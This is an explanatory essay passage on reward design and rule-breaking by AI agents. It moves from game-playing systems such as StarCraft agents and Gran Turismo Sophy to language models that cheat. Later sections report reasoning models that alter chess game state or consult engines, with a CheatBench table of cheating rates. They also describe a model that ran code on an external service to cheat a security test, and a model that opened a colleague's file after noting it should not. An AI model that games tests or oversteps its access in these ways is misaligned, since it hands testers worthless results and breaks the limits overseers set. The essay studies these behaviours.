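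Something similar happened in small StarCraft II battles. Researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including the shields of Protoss units, which recover over time. The agents learned to let the shields recover so that they could damage them again. Both strategies stayed within the game and its rules, but the designers had mistakenly chosen rewards that favoured them.

### Unwritten rules

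Suits defines playing a game as trying to reach a goal using only permitted means, under rules that forbid more efficient ones. Players accept these rules only because they make the game possible. Suits calls this acceptance the *lusory attitude*, and Reiland, in *Squid Games and the Lusory Attitude*, labels the condition voluntariness.

In Suits's example, Smith wants to get from A to C to hear a concert. Somebody tells him that he may not take the quick way through B, although B is safe. Smith wants to abolish the rule. Jones wants to keep it because he is racing Robinson to C by a route that avoids B. When Smith asks why the rule should apply to him, Jones replies, "They must have thought you were in the race."

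An agent rewarded only for reaching C is more like Smith than Jones, and would take the quick way if it could. AlphaGo couldn't, because its software offered only legal moves. Its perfect record of following the rules is therefore no evidence of whether it would have avoided illegal moves had they been available.

In sport, players can also break rules without ending the game. Suits mentions rules with a fixed penalty, as in ice hockey, which a player may sensibly break for an advantage. Black (2026), in *When a Foul is Not a Foul*, calls this a strategic foul. Black's example is from the 96th minute of the 2020 European football championship final, when the Italian defender Giorgio Chiellini pulled back England's Bukayo Saka by the collar to stop an attack, and received a yellow card. Black distinguishes this from cheating, which depends on concealment. A strategic foul can still succeed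 when the referee sees and punishes it.

Philosophers disagree about whether such fouls are acceptable. In Black's summary, Fraleigh objects that they interfere with the skills a sport is meant to test. Russell compares them to paying a toll to cross a bridge and groups them with other "competitive shenanigans" that sport can tolerate despite moral misgivings. *Strategic Fouls* (2017) argues that many of these fouls deserve to be excused even if they are unjustified.

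Russell's toll describes well how a reward-maximising agent treats any penalty. Suppose a foul prevents an attack worth 0.3 goals on average, and the punishment reduces the team's goal difference by 0.1. An agent rewarded for goal difference would commit that foul every time. Many human players would too, but some would hold back out of respect for the opponent or fear of a bad reputation. Unless its reward includes such considerations, the agent has no reason to hold back.

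Frequent fouls can also change what a sport tests. Basketball teams used to foul Shaquille O'Neal deliberately because he was poor at free throws, until the National Basketball Association changed its rules to make the tactic less effective. Black argues that in such cases the penalty may simply be too small. Agents are likely to find fouls with penalties that are too small quickly, because they try so many strategies in training.

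Unlike a foul, gamesmanship stays within the written rules but violates what players consider fair. AlphaStar's bursts of speed broke no rule of StarCraft, but Fraleigh's concern about skill still applies if the match was meant to test strategy. However, human professionals also win partly by being fast. DeepMind settled the matter for its later games by agreeing on explicit limits, which turned an unwritten expectation into a rule.

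### How Gran Turismo Sophy learned manners

Expectations are much harder to write down in motor racing, where drivers must compete hard without driving dangerously. Gran Turismo Sophy, a program from Sony AI, races in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how Sophy's designers taught it both to win and to race acceptably.

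Sophy's developers first rewarded it for progress along the track and penalised it for leaving the course or hitting a wall. This made it fast, but not a good racer, because it could earn plenty of reward by safely following a quick opponent. They then added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing ground. Without the penalty, Sophy could have earned unlimited reward by repeatedly dropping back and passing the same car, a loop like the one in CoastRunners.

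Collisions were harder to handle. In top competitions, human stewards decide who caused a collision and whether to penalize them. The rules are ambiguous, and stewards consider the context, such as how the contact affected the cars afterwards. Sophy received only a signal from the game that two cars had touched.

The designers tried to work out who was to blame for each collision and penalise Sophy accordingly. But as their model of blame became more accurate, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting driving much too aggressive. This may be because a penalty based on blame doesn't deter an agent from causing collisions that will appear to be the other driver's fault.

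For the final races, they penalised Sophy for every collision, whoever had caused it. Hitting a car from behind carried an extra penalty of

$$-\lVert v - v_i \rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the velocity of Sophy's car and $v_i$ that of the car in front. If both are travelling in the same direction, running into a car at 20 km/h above its speed costs four times as much as at 10 km/h above it.

These penalties were not enough for the Circuit de la Sarthe, the very fast track used for the Le Mans 24-hour race. Raising the general collision penalty made Sophy too timid, so the designers instead added a penalty there for particular kinds of contact, such as sideswiping another car on a straight.

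Sophy's sportsmanship also depended on its training opponents. Copies of Sophy brake at almost the same point, so an agent that races only against copies never learns to expect a person who brakes slightly earlier. It runs into the person's car and is penalized. The designers therefore used a mixture of opponents, including earlier agents and the game's own slower cars. Sophy became too aggressive when it trained only against the game's cars, and less competitive when it trained against an aggressive opponent.

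People made the final choice of which versions of Sophy to race. A committee reviewed statistics and videos of saved versions, and test drivers raced against the best candidates. For the October race at Sarthe, the designers used one version for the crowded first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one.

Sophy raced as a team of four cars against four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers. The human team won the first event in July 2021 by 86 points to 70. Sophy was faster than any of the drivers, but penalties were a major reason for its defeat. It won the rematch that October by 104 to 52. By then the designers had also enlarged the network and changed the training, so better racing etiquette accounted for only part of the improvement.

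At Sarthe in October, Sophy still received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings. A separate experiment shows the importance of the collision rewards more clearly. When the designers removed parts of them, Sophy became notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards considered these versions much too unsportsmanlike.

Sophy also did well when tested with slower reactions, a kind of test that AlphaStar lacked. Its normal reaction time was 23 to 30 milliseconds, compared with the 200 to 250 often quoted for professional athletes. Wurman's team retrained it with delays of up to 250 milliseconds, and it still set superhuman lap times on the one track they tried. They tested only solo laps, so the results do not show how Sophy would have handled sudden moves by other drivers.

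Some of Sophy's driving was unanticipated as well. Igor Fraga, a champion who raced against its lap times, said its way of taking corners "was not a possibility before because we never realized it". But Sophy could not have learned the unfair strategy of hiding in a human driver's blind spot, because its training opponents could all see the cars behind them.

Sony's researchers have since tried other ways to specify racing etiquette. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) lists the rewards of a later Sophy, which include a penalty for any collision and another meant to depend on fault. In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025), the researchers compared saved versions of their agent with a human champion. They considered only versions that spent less time in contact with other cars than the champion had in his worst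 attempt, and chose the one that won by the largest margin. This method avoids defining blame, but it treats all contact alike, and the game controlled the opposing cars in those races.

### Reasoning models that tampered with chess games

General-purpose language models playing a game can often do more than make legal moves. In 2025 the organisation Palisade Research had several of them play against Stockfish, a very strong chess engine. Morris (2025), in *Sore loser*, reports that some models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, turned to Stockfish for help. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) recounts that some also changed the state of the game instead of playing on. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before acting, did this unprompted in a substantial share of games. The older models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after a hint that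 normal play would not work. *Winning at All Cost* (2025) describes similar tampering in tic-tac-toe, including by OpenAI's o3-mini.

These models were told to win, so the tampering served that goal. It would also work against a perfect opponent, since changing the position makes the opponent's skill irrelevant. But it breaks the rules of chess and involves acting outside the game, which none of the five strategies in the table clearly does.

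The opponent was a program, so no person lost a chess game unfairly. The testers were affected, because they had asked for a win and received a worthless one. The argument about designed competition does not apply to this harm, because it only explains why an agent acts against its opponent.

Newer models still do this, though their rates vary enormously. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, gave nine agents chess and Go positions that they could win. The prompts described the games as a tournament between models to test their playing ability, and the opponents were actually Stockfish and KataGo. Phan's team counted any attempt to get help from an engine or alter the game as cheating, even if it failed. Their benchmark also covers nine other kinds of task, from mathematics to creative writing:

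| Agent | Cheating in board games | Average score over all ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |

The wording of the task can matter as much as the choice of model. Phan's team also repeated another chess evaluation from 2026 with one sentence of its instructions changed. The original sentence described a test of the ability to beat the best chess algorithms, and the new one described a test of chess ability with other players. GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 30% to zero. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but Astra's drop is too large to be luck.

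No language model can beat the best engines by its own play, so a model given the original sentence might reasonably have thought the testers wanted it to use outside help. This is a good objection to counting every such case as cheating. It is less convincing for the models that changed the position in 2025, because rewriting the board, unlike asking an engine for advice, is not a way of choosing chess moves. It also does not explain the high rates in the benchmark's own games, which started from winning positions.

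Those games did not explicitly forbid engine help, because Phan and colleagues wanted to know whether models would respect an unwritten rule. They argue that an interviewer can expect independent work without listing every form of dishonesty. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions made a large difference for some models, as the collision penalties did for Sophy. It cut GPT-6 Astra's average cheating rate over the ten categories from 47% to 3%, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 46% to 13%. It had much less effect on others, and Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated in 87% of its chess games.

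### From game agents to systems with broader goals

Game agents are good evidence that training for a goal can produce methods nobody specified in advance. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same process leads to both brilliant discoveries and unwanted exploits, and the games support this. CoastRunners and Go differ mainly in how well the reward matched what the designers wanted. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully so that models do not settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

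The games are not evidence that capable programs come to want to defeat people. The designers of Libratus and AlphaGo gave them opponents, and nothing in the training rewarded either program for harming those opponents outside the game.

The games are also not evidence that capable programs respect rules, since most of these agents could not have broken them. A system that can write and run code has many more ways to do so. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a model that was given a computer-security test that had accidentally become impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an external service.

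Consent is another important difference. Lee Sedol and the poker professionals had agreed to play against an opponent that would try to beat them. A system with a broader goal, such as getting the best price for a company, deals with customers who may not think of themselves as opponents at all. An aggressive bluff is fair in poker because the players have accepted bluffing, and that justification does not extend to customers who have not.

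Cheating rates in the chess results depend heavily on the model and the instructions, so the results do not show that such systems will inevitably cheat. Training also seems able to reduce cheating quickly. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* reports a rate of 80% for Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, and 2% for Claude Opus 5, released a month later. These are different models, so the change in training may not be the only reason for the drop.

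Good conduct in one setting is weak evidence of good conduct in another. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated in Phan's board games but cheated in most of the other categories. Claude Opus 5 almost never cheated on the coding tasks but cheated in about half of its CheatBench episodes, averaged over nine categories. In one episode, it had to design a protein for a work assessment and found where a colleague's designs were stored. It wrote that it should not look at them, then opened the file.
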